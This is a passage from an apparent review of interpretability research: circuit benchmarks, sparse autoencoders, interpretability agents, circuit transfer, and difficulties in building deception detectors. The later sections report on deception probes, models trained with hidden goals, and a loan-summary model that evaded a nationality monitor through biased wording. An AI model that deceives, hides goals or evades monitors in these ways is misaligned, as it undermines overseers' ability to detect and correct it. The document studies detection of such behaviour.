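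Exact patching had the best CMD on IOI in GPT-2 small, at 0.02, but scored 0.49 on the same task in Qwen, another small model. On the model with the known circuit it scored 0.28, worse than chance. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they ran it on too few examples because it is slow, and that measuring connections one at a time may not predict the effect of removing many together.

The same thing happened to a newer method in a 2025 competition built on the benchmark. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports that a method for tracing whole paths through the model scored 0.02 on IOI in GPT-2 and 0.57 in Qwen. Other entrants improved on the earlier methods by averaging several methods' ratings, or by discarding connections whose estimated effect changed sign between samples of the data. On IOI, these changes improved CMD by at most about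 0.01, because the existing methods already had nearly perfect scores.

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that another attribution method, RelP, did best on the benchmark. RelP replaces the model's non-linear steps with linear ones that give the same result on the current input, and then calculates the gradients only once.

### Looking for the carried 1

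The other track starts from a hypothesis about how the model works, written as a small program. For two-digit addition, the program adds the ones, sets a variable to 1 if there is a digit to carry, and adds that variable to the tens. Researchers then check whether anything inside the model corresponds to this variable.

In the benchmark's example, the model reads 17 + 25, where the ones add to 12 and the carried digit is 1. The researcher replaces the features that supposedly hold this digit with their values from 30 + 47, where it is 0. If those features do hold it, the model should answer 32 instead of 42, because the tens lose the carried 1 and nothing else changes. A method's score is the percentage of such swaps that give the predicted answer.

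Mueller and colleagues compared several ways to divide activations into features. They used the ordinary dimensions of the activations (which they call neurons), SAE features, and principal components, which are the directions along which activations vary most. For each, they trained a mask to select the features that best matched the variable. They also tested DAS, which uses the hypothesis to learn its own directions.

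DAS usually did best, and SAE features were generally no better than neurons. One variable in the easy science questions was the position of the right answer in the list. For this variable, swaps based on DAS in Gemma 2 2B gave the predicted answer 76% of the time on average across layers, compared with 63% for neurons, 54% for SAE features and 43% for replacing the whole activation. SAE features did better than neurons in a few cases, mostly by small margins.

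The comparison with neurons is more damaging to SAEs than the comparison with DAS. DAS had the advantage of learning its directions from the target variable, whereas neurons and SAE features both existed beforehand and were selected in the same way. Training an SAE takes a lot of compute, and here it gave no improvement over the neurons already in the model.

No method did well on the carried digit. Every method was at chance in Gemma, and the best average in Llama was 52%. When every method fails, the hypothesis that the model uses the variable is at least as doubtful as the methods, and Mueller and colleagues acknowledge that these models may have no such variable. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for instance, added 36 and 59 without carrying. If Llama adds in a similar way, a method that correctly finds no carried digit still gets a low score.

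High scores can also be misleading. In the 2025 competition, one team extended DAS with non-linear transformations and raised the average score for identifying a city's continent in Llama from 75% to 83%. But Arad and colleagues warn that such flexible methods can locate almost any variable, including ones the model does not have, and ask for further controls.

### Testing sparse autoencoders on names

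MIB did not test SAEs on IOI, but an earlier study had. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, used what was already known about the IOI circuit to build a set of reference features. They described each sentence by three properties: the name that should be the answer, the repeated name, and which of the two came first. To get the feature for "Mary" as the answer, they averaged the activations over all sentences with that answer and subtracted the average over all sentences. Changing the answer from Mary to Alice then takes one subtraction and one addition:

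$$a_{\text{edited}} = a - u_{\text{Mary}} + u_{\text{Alice}}$$

where *a* is the activation and each *u* is a reference feature. These edits agreed with patching in the activation from a real sentence about Alice more than 80% of the time. So simple features that control the model do exist for this task, and it is fair to ask whether an SAE can find equally useful ones.

The team trained some SAEs on IOI sentences and others on general web text. To avoid penalising an SAE for dividing up the task in an unexpected way, they used a search procedure to choose which features to change for each sentence, regardless of what the features meant. In the SAEs trained on IOI sentences, changing two to six features could change the order of the names and, to a small extent, the answer. The SAEs trained on web text often needed changes to 32 or more features, and some of these edits replaced nearly everything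 the SAE had represented. The web-text SAEs did no better than SAEs trained on IOI sentences with their directions fixed at random.

The web-text SAEs are more relevant to safety, since researchers looking for an unknown problem cannot collect examples of it to train on. Many of these SAEs' features were easy to interpret. Some responded to particular names in particular positions, matching the known roles of the attention heads. Reading the features alone would have given a researcher a much better opinion of these SAEs than trying to use them.

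Makelov and colleagues also found that SAEs can miss a signal that affects the model's output. At one name-mover head, the answer and the repeated name had about equal influence on the output, but the SAEs learned many features for individual answers and hardly any for individual repeated names. The reference features for the repeated names were slightly smaller. When the researchers shrank the answer's part of the activations, features for the repeated name began to appear. An SAE could miss a signal of deception in the same way if the same activation contained a slightly larger signal.

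The researchers had not tuned their SAEs thoroughly, and they caution that an SAE can fail these tests and still be useful. The result therefore counts against the SAEs they trained more than against SAEs in general. However, the benchmark results a year later, on publicly released SAEs and larger models, were also unfavorable to SAEs.

### Agents and the published answers

Researchers have begun using AI agents to run interpretability experiments, and published circuits seem to provide known answers for testing these agents. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) tested an agent built on Claude Opus 4.1, a 2025 model, on six circuits that people had already explained. Two were for IOI, in different models, and the others were for comparing years, completing acronyms, recalling the colour of an object and tracking which box holds which item.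 The circuits ranged from 8 to 64 attention heads.

The researchers told the agent which components belonged to each circuit, and the agent had to work out what each one did. It could look at where a head attended, patch activations, and read a component's output as scores for the next token. In each round it proposed several hypotheses and designed experiments to test them, some using new sentences it wrote. It averaged 4.5 rounds and 14.2 tool calls per component. Claude then grouped components with similar roles, and GPT-5 matched each explanation to one of the published descriptions.

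The agent seemed competitive with the human experts, although it rarely matched them perfectly. But a simpler system, in which Claude received a fixed batch of results and wrote its explanation in one step without designing any experiments, did about as well. The score therefore did not reward the agent for testing its ideas. Matching was also easy for three of the six circuits, which had only two or three published descriptions to choose from.

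Haklay and colleagues looked into the disagreements and found that some of the published answers were doubtful. One paper had described a head in Pythia-160M as attending to the previous token, but on 150 passages of ordinary text, the head attended most to that token only 42% of the time. In the box-tracking circuit, the original researchers had labelled 40 heads as fetching the correct item. Across 500 examples, one of these heads attended most to the correct item 90% of the time and never favoured a wrong one. Another attended most to the correct item in only 17% of cases and its output favoured a wrong item in 66%, so an agent that described this head accurately would have lost marks.

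Agreement with the published answers was no more reliable, because a high score could come from experiments, memory or a good guess. Claude listed the IOI circuit's heads and their roles from memory when the researchers asked about it without providing any experimental results. GPT-5, the judge, also recalled parts of the circuit. During the experiments, Claude had not mentioned recognising the task, and it mostly used different terms from the original paper. On the box-tracking task, Claude said it did not know the circuit but still guessed a mechanism close to the published one.

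To see how much the experiments mattered, Haklay and colleagues mixed scrambled values into the results that Claude received on IOI. Performance changed little until the scrambled part exceeded 70%, then fell sharply, so Claude was not relying on memory alone. The stability at lower levels is harder to interpret, because Claude might have remembered the answer or recovered the real pattern from the unscrambled part.

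The team then proposed a measure that needs no published answers. If two heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should barely change the model's predictions. The researchers exchanged the weights that control where each head attends, and separately the weights that control what it copies, and took the average change in the predictions as the distance between the two heads. A good grouping puts heads close to others in their own group and far from the rest. For each head, the standard silhouette score expresses this as

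$$s = \frac{b - a}{\max(a, b)}$$

where *a* is the average distance to the other heads in its group and *b* is the average distance to the heads in the nearest other group. The score runs from −1 to 1.

Across the five circuits Haklay and colleagues tested this way, the human experts' groupings averaged between 0.02 and 0.21, and random groupings between −0.28 and −0.18. The agent's averages fell between these, from −0.13 to 0.07. In four of the five circuits, groupings with higher scores also tended to match the experts' more closely. The measure avoids memorised answers, but it tests only whether the right heads are together, so a system could group the heads perfectly and still describe every group wrongly. The researchers present it as a proof of concept.

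Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, dealt with memorisation by using less familiar circuits. They left out IOI and used 84 small networks that other researchers had trained to follow known programs, such as counting or sorting. They then tried the same agent design on a circuit from Llama 3 8B that adds three numbers. That circuit was published after the reported training cut-offs of the models that ran the agent.

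| Model running the agent | Programs identified, small networks | Llama components explained correctly | Partly | Wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83% | 1 of 10 | 2 | 7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 75% | 8 of 10 | 2 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 63% | 6 of 10 | 3 | 1 |

The model that did best on the small networks did worst on the real one. It often treated a component as a cause of the answer when the component's output only correlated with the answer, a mistake that earlier work on probes had exposed. Ten components in one circuit are too few to rank the three models, and the researchers had to work out the components' correct roles themselves. But the reversal shows that a high score on the small networks did not guarantee a good result on the real one.

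Khan and colleagues did not run a fourth model, Qwen3-Coder, on the Llama circuit, because it had identified only 25% of the programs. Using the testbed to save effort was reasonable, but nobody checked whether Qwen3-Coder would also have failed on Llama.

It is also hard to tell from a right answer how an agent reached it. Khan and colleagues gave 31 of the small networks to Claude Code, a general coding agent, without prescribing a procedure. It identified as many of the programs as their own system did, but it intervened on the network in only 15 cases. In 4 cases it worked out the program from the example inputs and outputs without loading the network. Relying on this shortcut would be dangerous with a model that hides its goals.

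### When a failure misleads

A method can score badly because the hypothesis is wrong, as with the carried digit, or because researchers tested it in the wrong place. Earlier studies of subject-verb agreement measured neurons at the output of each MLP, where their contributions are already mixed together. These studies found that neurons needed much larger circuits than SAE features, which supported the common belief that neurons are a poor unit of explanation. When Arora and colleagues measured the neurons' own activations in Llama 3.1 8B, the circuits were about 100 times smaller. Switching to RelP closed the remaining gap with SAEs, and about 200 neurons then reproduced nearly all of the model's preference for the correct verb form.

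A researcher who stopped using neurons after the earlier result would have discarded a method that works as well as SAEs on this task and needs no extra training. Before giving up on a method, it is worth checking that someone who wanted it to succeed has had a chance to set it up. A public benchmark helps with this because a method's developers can submit their own version.

SAEs raise a different difficulty because researchers often want them for discovery. DAS requires researchers to start with a hypothesis about what the model represents, which they can't write for a hidden goal they haven't thought of. An SAE needs no hypothesis, so it might be useful even if it gives poor control over known variables. In terms of the earlier calculation, a useful discovery tool may be little more likely to pass these tests than a useless one, so failing them is weak evidence against its value for discovery.

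*Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, an audit of GPT-2 small on IOI, gives a modest example. It compared SAE features between sentences the model completed correctly and sentences it got wrong. The feature most strongly associated with failure was labeled "cryptographic keys". It was active almost only when the object changing hands was "the keys", and the model failed on 42 of the 45 sentences with that object, compared with 19 of the other 255. The researchers had not designed the sentences to test the object's effect, and earlier work had treated the objects as interchangeable.

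Tests did not support the obvious explanation that the model confused door keys with encryption keys and that this disrupted its handling of the names. Removing the feature slightly lowered accuracy on those sentences, from 6.7% to 4.4%. The feature ranked first in only one of five repetitions with newly generated sentences, although the trouble with "the keys" appeared in all five. A simple classifier also predicted failures just as well from the raw activations as from the SAE features. The SAE had drawn attention to a real problem but suggested the wrong cause, and the researchers could establish both because the checks were easy to run on IOI. Sorting the errors by object would have revealed the same problem, but someone would have had to think of doing that.

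## How far an explanation holds beyond the examples it came from

An explanation of how a model does a task comes from particular examples and may not hold for others, such as the IOI sentences about "the keys" that GPT-2 small usually got wrong. Deception is very different from grammar or arithmetic, but researchers have measured how well explanations transfer across smaller changes in wording, task or model.

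Before researchers can say that a mechanism generalizes, they have to decide what must stay the same. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, proposes five kinds of correspondence between models. Components may do the same job (functional), sit at a similar depth (positional), appear at a similar point in training (developmental), interact with other components in a similar way (relational), or occupy a similar region of the space of weights or activations (configurational). Trott treats the functional kind as the minimum for calling two circuits the same. The distinctions are also useful for comparing how one model handles two wordings or two tasks.

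### Rewording a task

In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao tested whether a circuit found on one version of a task works on another, using GPT-2 small, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. The four tasks were IOI, addition, entity binding and continuing a repeated series of names. In entity binding, the model reads that the medicine is in box D and the rose is in box C, and must complete "Box D contains the".

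The researchers wrote 32 variants of these tasks and compared only variants that differed in one respect, such as the number of names or the use of "Person X" instead of "Mary". For each variant they used a form of attribution patching on 600 prompts to find a circuit with 5% of the model's connections. They then measured faithfulness on 200 new prompts. The loss from using variant *i*'s circuit on variant *j* is

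$$\Delta_{i \to j} = f(C_j, D_j) - f(C_i, D_j)$$

where *C* is a circuit, *D* a set of test prompts and *f* the faithfulness. They counted a transfer as a failure only if the loss was larger than the choice of test prompts could explain, which was typically about 6 percentage points.

| Task | Pairs of variants | Transfer both ways | One way only | Neither way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 21 | 3 | 14 | 4 |
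| Entity binding | 101 | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 5 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Repeated series | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 136 | 43 | 86 | 7 |

In many of the one-way results, the circuit from a harder version of a task also works on an easier version. In Llama, the circuit for IOI sentences with three names scored 0.98 on both three-name and two-name sentences. The two-name circuit scored 0.90 on two-name sentences but only 0.57 on three-name sentences. The other two models showed the same asymmetry. Rai and colleagues suggest that in one-way cases one mechanism may include the other, or the two may partly overlap. For these sentences, at least, a researcher who wanted a circuit with wide coverage would do better to start from the harder version.

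They regard the seven cases in which two circuits each failed on the other's sentences as their strongest evidence that one task can involve different mechanisms. In all three models, this happened with the circuits for names and for the labels "Person X" and "Person Y". In GPT-2 small, the name circuit scored 0.56 on labels, compared with 0.83 for the label circuit. The label circuit scored 0.60 on names, compared with 0.73 for the name circuit. The same rule solves both versions of the sentence. Wang and colleagues based their explanation of IOI on sentences with names, so it may not cover sentences with labels.

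The totals need careful interpretation, partly because entity binding accounts for about three quarters of the pairs. Each one-way pair also contains one successful transfer, so 172 of the 272 individual transfers (63%) succeeded. The margin of error accounts for random variation in the test prompts but not in the search for the circuit. Qwen's circuit for three-item lists scored 0.41 on its own test prompts, while the circuits for all six other list lengths scored at least 0.82 on those same prompts. When the three-item circuit fails elsewhere, the most likely reason is that the search went badly.

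The addition variants, which included sums of two or three numbers and questions such as "What is the sum of 20 and 40?", produced no two-way failures. Every circuit scored between 0.90 and 1.03 on each variant the researchers tested it on. In the two one-way failures, the circuits lost about 3 points or less, whereas one entity-binding circuit lost 66. But five pairs in one model are a small sample. The researchers left out the other two models, which did poorly on addition and split many numbers into several tokens.

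### One score for two mechanisms

Rai and colleagues also tested the reverse case, in which one circuit covers two mechanisms. They mixed addition and entity-binding prompts in equal parts and searched Llama for a single circuit of the usual size.

| Prompts used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
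| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The separate circuits were nearly useless on each other's task, but the mixed circuit did at least as well as either of them. Of its connections, 28% belonged to both separate circuits, 15% only to the addition circuit, 55% only to the entity-binding circuit and 2% to neither. It was therefore mostly a combination of the two circuits rather than a general mechanism that the separate searches had missed.

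Faithfulness cannot reveal such a mixture of mechanisms because it measures only what the model loses when everything outside the circuit is ablated. Sums can run through one set of connections and boxes through another, and connections that are idle on a given prompt do not lower the score. The other two tests that Wang and colleagues proposed, completeness and minimality, would not necessarily reveal the mixture either. A circuit that contains both mechanisms in full is complete, and it can also pass the minimality test because each part is needed for some of the prompts. A researcher who gave such a circuit a single interpretation could therefore be wrong despite good scores on all three tests.

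Mixing did not always have this effect. With a cruder attribution method, the mixed circuit for the same two tasks scored 0.71 on addition and only 0.08 on entity binding. Rai and colleagues therefore say that mixing can happen without lowering the score, not that it usually does.

To address this, the researchers grouped the prompts by which connections mattered for each one, then looked for a circuit in each group. For the seven pairs that had failed in both directions, the grouping largely separated the two variants without using their labels, although the researchers had set the number of groups beforehand. For the other pairs, the resulting circuits were not consistently more distinct than circuits from random groups. The method can therefore reveal large differences in mechanism but cannot reliably find small ones.

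### Digits, words and code

Other studies support the finding that arithmetic circuits persist when the wording changes. Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026), in *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, compared circuits for ten tasks in five models. In one task the model calculated expressions such as 2 * 1 + 3, and in another it solved the same kind of problem written in number words. The two circuits had similar connections and could perform similar sets of other tasks. In a third task the model saw the expression in digits but only had to write it out in words. The circuit for this task did not closely resemble the one for calculating, so the circuits depended more on whether the model had to calculate than on whether the input was in digits or words.

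Arithmetic circuits had little in common with those for subject-verb agreement, gendered pronouns and word categories. Kisako and colleagues looked hardest for an overlap in parsing, because linguists have long compared the nested structure of sentences with that of formulas. In one task, the model had to identify which part of 6 + 2 * 5 to calculate first. In another, it had to identify the main word of the innermost phrase in "many students study". Neither task's circuit could do the other task.

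Two circuits with few connections in common may still depend on each other, because a few shared connections can account for much of each circuit's performance. For example, Rai and colleagues' circuits for "10 + 50 =" and for the same kind of sum written in words shared only 35% of their combined connections, yet each worked almost perfectly on the other's prompts. This transfer suggests a single mechanism, although the low overlap would have suggested two.

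In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) gave three Llama 3 models the same problems as equations, Python code and word problems, and ranked individual MLP neurons in the later layers by their effect on the answer. The three rankings overlapped most among the top 50 to 100 neurons in each layer. For addition and subtraction, performance stayed almost as high when the researchers kept only the shared MLP neurons in these layers and left attention and the earlier layers intact. Ablating the shared neurons quickly damaged performance, while ablating as many random neurons had little effect.

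Naganna and colleagues then took problems that a model solved in one format but not in another, and copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one. In Llama 3 8B, copying the activations of about 50 neurons per layer corrected more than 97% of addition and subtraction errors and 80% to 85% of multiplication errors. Copying those of random neurons corrected almost none. The researchers conclude that most such failures come from wrong activations in a shared circuit, not from a separate circuit for each format.

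The repair shows only that the rest of the model uses these neurons in the same way in both formats, not that the model computes their activations in the same way. The successful run had already produced the right answer, and many of the copied neurons promote particular results, so copying them may simply have transferred the answer to the failed run. Naganna and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Mamidanna and colleagues that suggests the computation differs, because the attention heads that bring the numbers to the final position in plain sums were not enough for word problems or code.

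The neurons' roles also varied somewhat between formats. The researchers sorted the neurons by the kinds of rule that Nikankin and colleagues had described, such as responding to a range of results. On average, only 30.6% of the shared neurons followed exactly the same kinds of rule in all three formats. This test is strict because one neuron can follow several kinds of rule. The average overlap was 64%. In Trott's terms, these results are good evidence of a functional correspondence between formats in the last stage of the calculation, but weaker evidence of a relational correspondence, since different heads may supply the numbers.

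### Parts that serve several tasks

In *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) tested whether the IOI circuit is also used for tasks other than IOI. They chose a second task that they expected to need similar steps, in which the model reads a list such as "a blue pencil, a black necklace, and a yellow lighter" and must give the colour of one object. GPT-2 Small did this poorly, so they used the larger GPT-2 Medium. They first found the IOI circuit again in that model.

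Of the 32 most important attention heads, 25 (78%) were the same for indirect object identification (IOI) and the colour task. In both, some heads detect a repeated word and mover heads copy an answer from earlier in the text. The repetition marks the name to avoid in IOI, but the object to look for in the colour task. Inhibition heads pass this information to the mover heads in IOI, while three other heads do so in the colour task. The inhibition heads were also active in the colour task, but they attended to right and wrong colours alike and so gave no useful signal.

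GPT-2 Medium always named one of the three colours in the list but chose the right one only 49.6% of the time. The researchers forced four heads to attend to the two wrong colours. Three were inhibition heads, and the fourth lowers the score of whatever it attends to. Accuracy rose to 93.7%, with no new errors. As the IOI explanation predicted, the mover heads also attended less to the wrong colours.

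The experiment required knowing the right answer, so it did not provide a practical way to improve the model. But it was a demanding test of the explanation. A relation between two groups of heads, which Wang and colleagues had discovered in sentences about names, correctly predicted what would happen in a task about coloured objects. This shared relation is stronger evidence of reuse than the 78% overlap. However, Merullo and colleagues had picked the second task because it resembled the first, and they note that a published circuit for comparing years has almost nothing in common with the IOI circuit.

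Li and Subramani (2026) found that overlap alone can mislead. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, they studied five models and six tasks, including IOI, addition and school science questions. When they built circuits from whole attention heads and MLPs, ablating another task's circuit reduced accuracy about as much as ablating the task's own circuit. The average difference was 0.7 percentage points with one attribution method and 5.4 with another. For circuits built from single neurons, the difference was 27 to 29 points.

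The neuron circuits had the opposite weakness. They differed for nearly every example, while the component circuits were much the same for every task. The neurons that appeared in at least half of a task's examples made up only about 4% of a typical example's circuit, compared with 78% to 89% for whole components. The attribution method also mattered a great deal. The component circuits that two methods found for the same task shared 23% of their combined components, while the circuits that one method found for two different tasks shared 56%.

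In one Llama model, 17 components belonged to the circuits for all six tasks. Fourteen were whole MLPs and three were attention heads, one of which attended mostly to the start of the text. Such general-purpose parts would probably also appear in a circuit for lying, and finding them there would reveal little about lying. Li and Subramani object that earlier work on reuse, including that of Merullo and colleagues, did not distinguish a shared algorithm from parts that every task needs. This objection is stronger against the 78% overlap than against the repair experiment, which tested what the shared heads do.

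Li and Subramani removed whole components, while Kisako and colleagues kept only selected connections between components, so these results need not conflict with the separation between arithmetic and grammar that Kisako and colleagues found. One MLP can serve both sums and sentences through different connections. Removing it damages both tasks, while keeping only the connections for sums leaves the model unable to handle sentences. Addition also stood out in the component circuits. Ablating the components in its circuit but not in another task's removed 95% of accuracy on addition, compared with 25% on the other tasks.

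### Across training and model size

In the agreement circuit that Yao and colleagues followed through training, the most important attention head changed while the behaviour stayed much the same. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) had earlier studied how such changes affect an explanation. They worked out the algorithm Pythia-160M uses for indirect object identification (IOI) at the end of training, then measured how much of the relevant effect passed through each step of that algorithm in checkpoints saved during training.

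Individual heads changed roles during training, but the steps they carried out stayed important. One head became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped acting as one at about 30 billion, while others took over the work. Once the circuit had formed, the heads that act directly on the answer accounted for more than 70% of the relevant effect, and the earlier steps generally accounted for more than half. The same steps were also important in larger Pythia models, up to 2.8 billion parameters, though the 160-million-parameter model did not use duplicate-token heads.

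The same type of attention head can have opposite effects in different models. In GPT-2 small, the negative name movers lower the score of the correct name. Tigges and colleagues found heads of this type in Pythia, but those lower the score of the wrong name, which helps the model. Merullo and colleagues found the same in GPT-2 Medium, where one such head affected the answer more than any other head in the circuit. A developer who ablated this type of head in two models could therefore improve one and make the other worse.

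Trott examined a simpler component, the attention head that attends to the token just before the current one, in nine training runs of each of four small Pythia models. These heads tended to appear after about 2 billion tokens of training in every size of model, but the layers they appeared in were much less consistent from run to run. A researcher looking for a known component in a new model may therefore have a good idea of when it forms, but must still search the model to find it. Trott measured only where the heads attend, not what they contribute to the model's predictions.

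All the Pythia models learned from the same data, which makes similar results across them more likely. Tigges and colleagues limit their conclusions to simple tasks and this one model family, and they tracked the algorithm in detail only for indirect object identification (IOI). They expect that results may be less consistent on harder tasks, which allow more ways to reach the answer.

### From short distances to long ones

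The entity-binding results give a rough idea of how transfer changes with distance from the original examples. In Qwen, Rai and colleagues found a circuit for questions about the first item in a list of eight and tested it on the other positions. It scored between 0.68 and 0.89 on the second to seventh items, but 0.27 on the eighth. A researcher who had stopped at the seventh item would have had little reason to expect this drop, so success over several short distances is weak evidence that a circuit will work at the next, longer one.

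An explanation's failure is more informative when the new examples are close to the ones it came from. To a person, replacing "Mary" with "Person X" leaves the indirect object identification (IOI) task unchanged, but in three models the circuits did not carry over. Lying is also a category that people defined, and it covers far more varied cases than IOI does, so it would be unsafe to assume that a circuit for lying about a price also explains lying about a goal.

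A single circuit found by searching across many kinds of lies could be a bundle of separate mechanisms. It might score high on every kind of lie in the collection but fail on a new kind, as some lie detectors have. A better check is to find a circuit for each kind of lie and test it on all the others, as Rai and colleagues did with simple tasks. If the circuits transferred in both directions, the case for a common mechanism would be much stronger.

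The components most likely to carry over to deception are the general-purpose ones, such as heads that detect repetition or copy words. They are also poor targets for a monitor or an edit, because a model uses them in honest answers too and ablating them would damage other abilities. Li and Subramani note that this concern applies less directly to steering, which leaves the components in place.

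## Why deception and goals are harder targets than grammar and sums

The fourth premise of the testbed argument is that trust in a method carries over from grammar and arithmetic to deception and hidden goals. Researchers came to trust these methods under unusually favourable conditions. The table compares those conditions with the ones for studying deception and refusal (declining a harmful request).

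| Condition | Agreement | Addition | Deception | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A certain label | Yes, from grammar | Yes, from arithmetic | Rarely | Usually, from the reply |
| Two inputs that differ in one relevant detail | "key" and "keys" | 36 + 59 and 36 + 58 | None known | Harmful and harmless versions of a request |
| An answer of one token | "is" or "are" | "95", in many models | Seldom | Seldom |
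| A definition without beliefs or aims | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Nothing for the model to gain by hiding it | Yes | Yes | No | Usually |

The lack of a one-token answer is the easiest gap to fill. Researchers can add "Did you respond truthfully?" to the end of a long conversation, fill in a one-word reply for the model, and read the activations at that word. The other gaps are harder to close. Minimal pairs, for example, are difficult to build.

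### Four attempts at a minimal pair

In subject-verb agreement, "The key to the cabinet" and "The keys to the cabinet" differ only in the number of the subject, and grammar determines which verb form is correct regardless of the model's internal state.

The simplest approach to studying deception is to put the same factual statement after two prompts, one telling the model to be honest and the other telling it to be dishonest. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained linear probes on such pairs in 2025. They ignored the last five tokens of each statement, which *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) explains as a way to capture the intent to be dishonest instead of the falsehood of the text. According to *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026), they then tested the probes on scenarios in which the model deceived without being told to.

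A probe can separate these training pairs by detecting the instruction. If the two instructions are equally common, the label "the instruction was deceptive" matches the label "the model lied" at a rate that *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) gives as

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[(1 - d_{\text{honest}}) + d_{\text{deceptive}}\big]$$

where *d* is how often the model lies under each instruction. A model that lies 10% of the time under the honest instruction and 70% of the time under the deceptive one gives a match of 80%. If the model always obeys, the match is perfect, and no test on those examples can tell whether the probe has learned to recognise lies or instructions. When the same study let a model give its own replies in a game, such probes did not rank its actual lies consistently. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) likewise found that one type of probe detected a deceptive prompt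 whether or not the model went on to deceive. That could still serve as a warning, but it is a warning about the prompt.

A second approach changes the motive for lying. In a scenario by Scheurer and colleagues, the model acts as a trading assistant and receives a confidential tip, which it might trade on against company policy. Its manager then asks whether it had inside information. Answering "no" would be a lie, but if the researcher deletes the tip, the same answer is true. Deleting the tip also changes the topic of the conversation and the information the model has, and it may change the trade itself. Activation patching between the two versions could therefore pick up any of these differences.

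The third approach keeps the prompt fixed and changes only the answer. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026), three models played 15 characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther and a medieval physician. The researchers followed each character prompt with either the false answer the model had given in character or the true answer it had given as an ordinary assistant. They scored probes by AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a randomly chosen lie as more deceptive than a randomly chosen honest answer, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

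In Llama 3.3 70B, the probe that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained on instructions scored 0.86 when true and false answers came with different prompts, but 0.44 when they shared one. A probe that reads the activations after the question "Did you lie?" fell from 0.90 to 0.33. A probe trained on lies and truths paired under the same prompt scored 0.91 and 0.90 in the same two tests. Changing one thing at a time, a practice that grammar research made routine, therefore exposed weak lie detectors and also helped in training a better one.

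This third pair is still flawed because a true answer breaks character and so disobeys the prompt. To measure the effect of obedience, von Klinski and colleagues used sums, because nobody could dispute which answer was false. They asked for 7 + 6 in square brackets and compared "(13)", which is right but breaks the instruction, with "[11]", which is wrong but follows it. All but one of the earlier probes scored below chance on such pairs, and the exception gave inverted results on other tests. Most probes therefore tended to treat the obedient wrong answer as the honest one.

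A fourth approach keeps the whole text the same and changes the model. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, used model organisms, which are models that researchers train to have a known flaw. Two of these were trained to pursue different hidden goals, and both deny having a particular goal that only one of them was trained to pursue. The wording is the same in both cases, so it can't reveal which model is lying. However, the two models' weights differ in many ways besides the goal, and the labels are valid only if each model knows what it was trained to pursue.

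Researchers can change a noun from singular to plural, but they can't directly change whether a model intends to deceive. To build a pair of inputs that differ in intention, they have to change something else and hope that the intention changes with it.

### Levels of deception, role-play and changed beliefs

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that the main obstacle to progress is a shortage of trustworthy examples. They adapt a scale of deception from research on animals. A stick insect deceives passively, because its body misleads predators whatever the insect does. An opossum that plays dead shows conditioned deception, a fixed response to a threat. A poker player who bluffs deceives strategically, choosing an action for its effect on the opponent's beliefs. A model fine-tuned to give wrong answers to users named Alice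 is probably closer to the opossum than to the poker player.

Researchers often cannot tell from a single observation whether a behaviour is a conditioned response or a strategy. Suppose a dog whines at the door as if it needs the toilet, then goes out and plays. It may intend to fool its owner, or it may have learned only that whining gets the door opened. If it keeps whining when the owner is plainly sceptical, habit becomes the more likely explanation. Researchers can test models in a similar way by changing what the supposed victim knows, but they have to design and check the tests for each scenario.

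Smith and colleagues discuss a model that summarised loan applications. Its training rewarded it for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe applicants of other nationalities more critically, which the monitor did not catch. It may have planned this, but Smith and colleagues think it more likely that it simply acquired a habit of harsher wording. If a detector of strategic deception does not flag this model, nobody can tell whether the detector has failed.

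Role-play can also be mistaken for deception. In MASK, a benchmark for honesty, one prompt casts the model as a secret service agent hiding a security breach from the President. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured the President that everything was secure and added stage directions about its posture and voice. MASK would label the reply dishonest, but a novelist who wrote the same scene would not be trying to deceive anyone. When Smith and colleagues asked Gemini who had probably written such prompts, it often guessed an AI safety researcher, but it seldom did so for prompts from real applications.

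Their third problem is with the usual way to label a lie, in which researchers ask a question neutrally, ask it again under pressure, and count a contradiction as a lie. This assumes that the pressure doesn't change what the model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini in its system prompt that it was Qwen, a different company's model, and found it very hard to make Gemini admit otherwise. The instruction "Pretend you are Qwen" did not have the same effect. They conclude that the first prompt probably changed what the model believed about itself, which would make its false claim sincere. Addition doesn't have this problem, because 36 + 59 is 95 under any prompt.

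People usually infer what an animal believes from what it does and what it wants. Researchers can assume a hungry animal wants food, but they have no agreed list of drives for a language model. A chatbot also acts only by producing text, so researchers cannot compare its words with its deeds. Smith and colleagues are therefore more hopeful about agents that use tools, whose actions can contradict what they say.

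### Five workarounds

Smith and colleagues consider five ways round these problems. They think each is worth pursuing but that none is enough alone.

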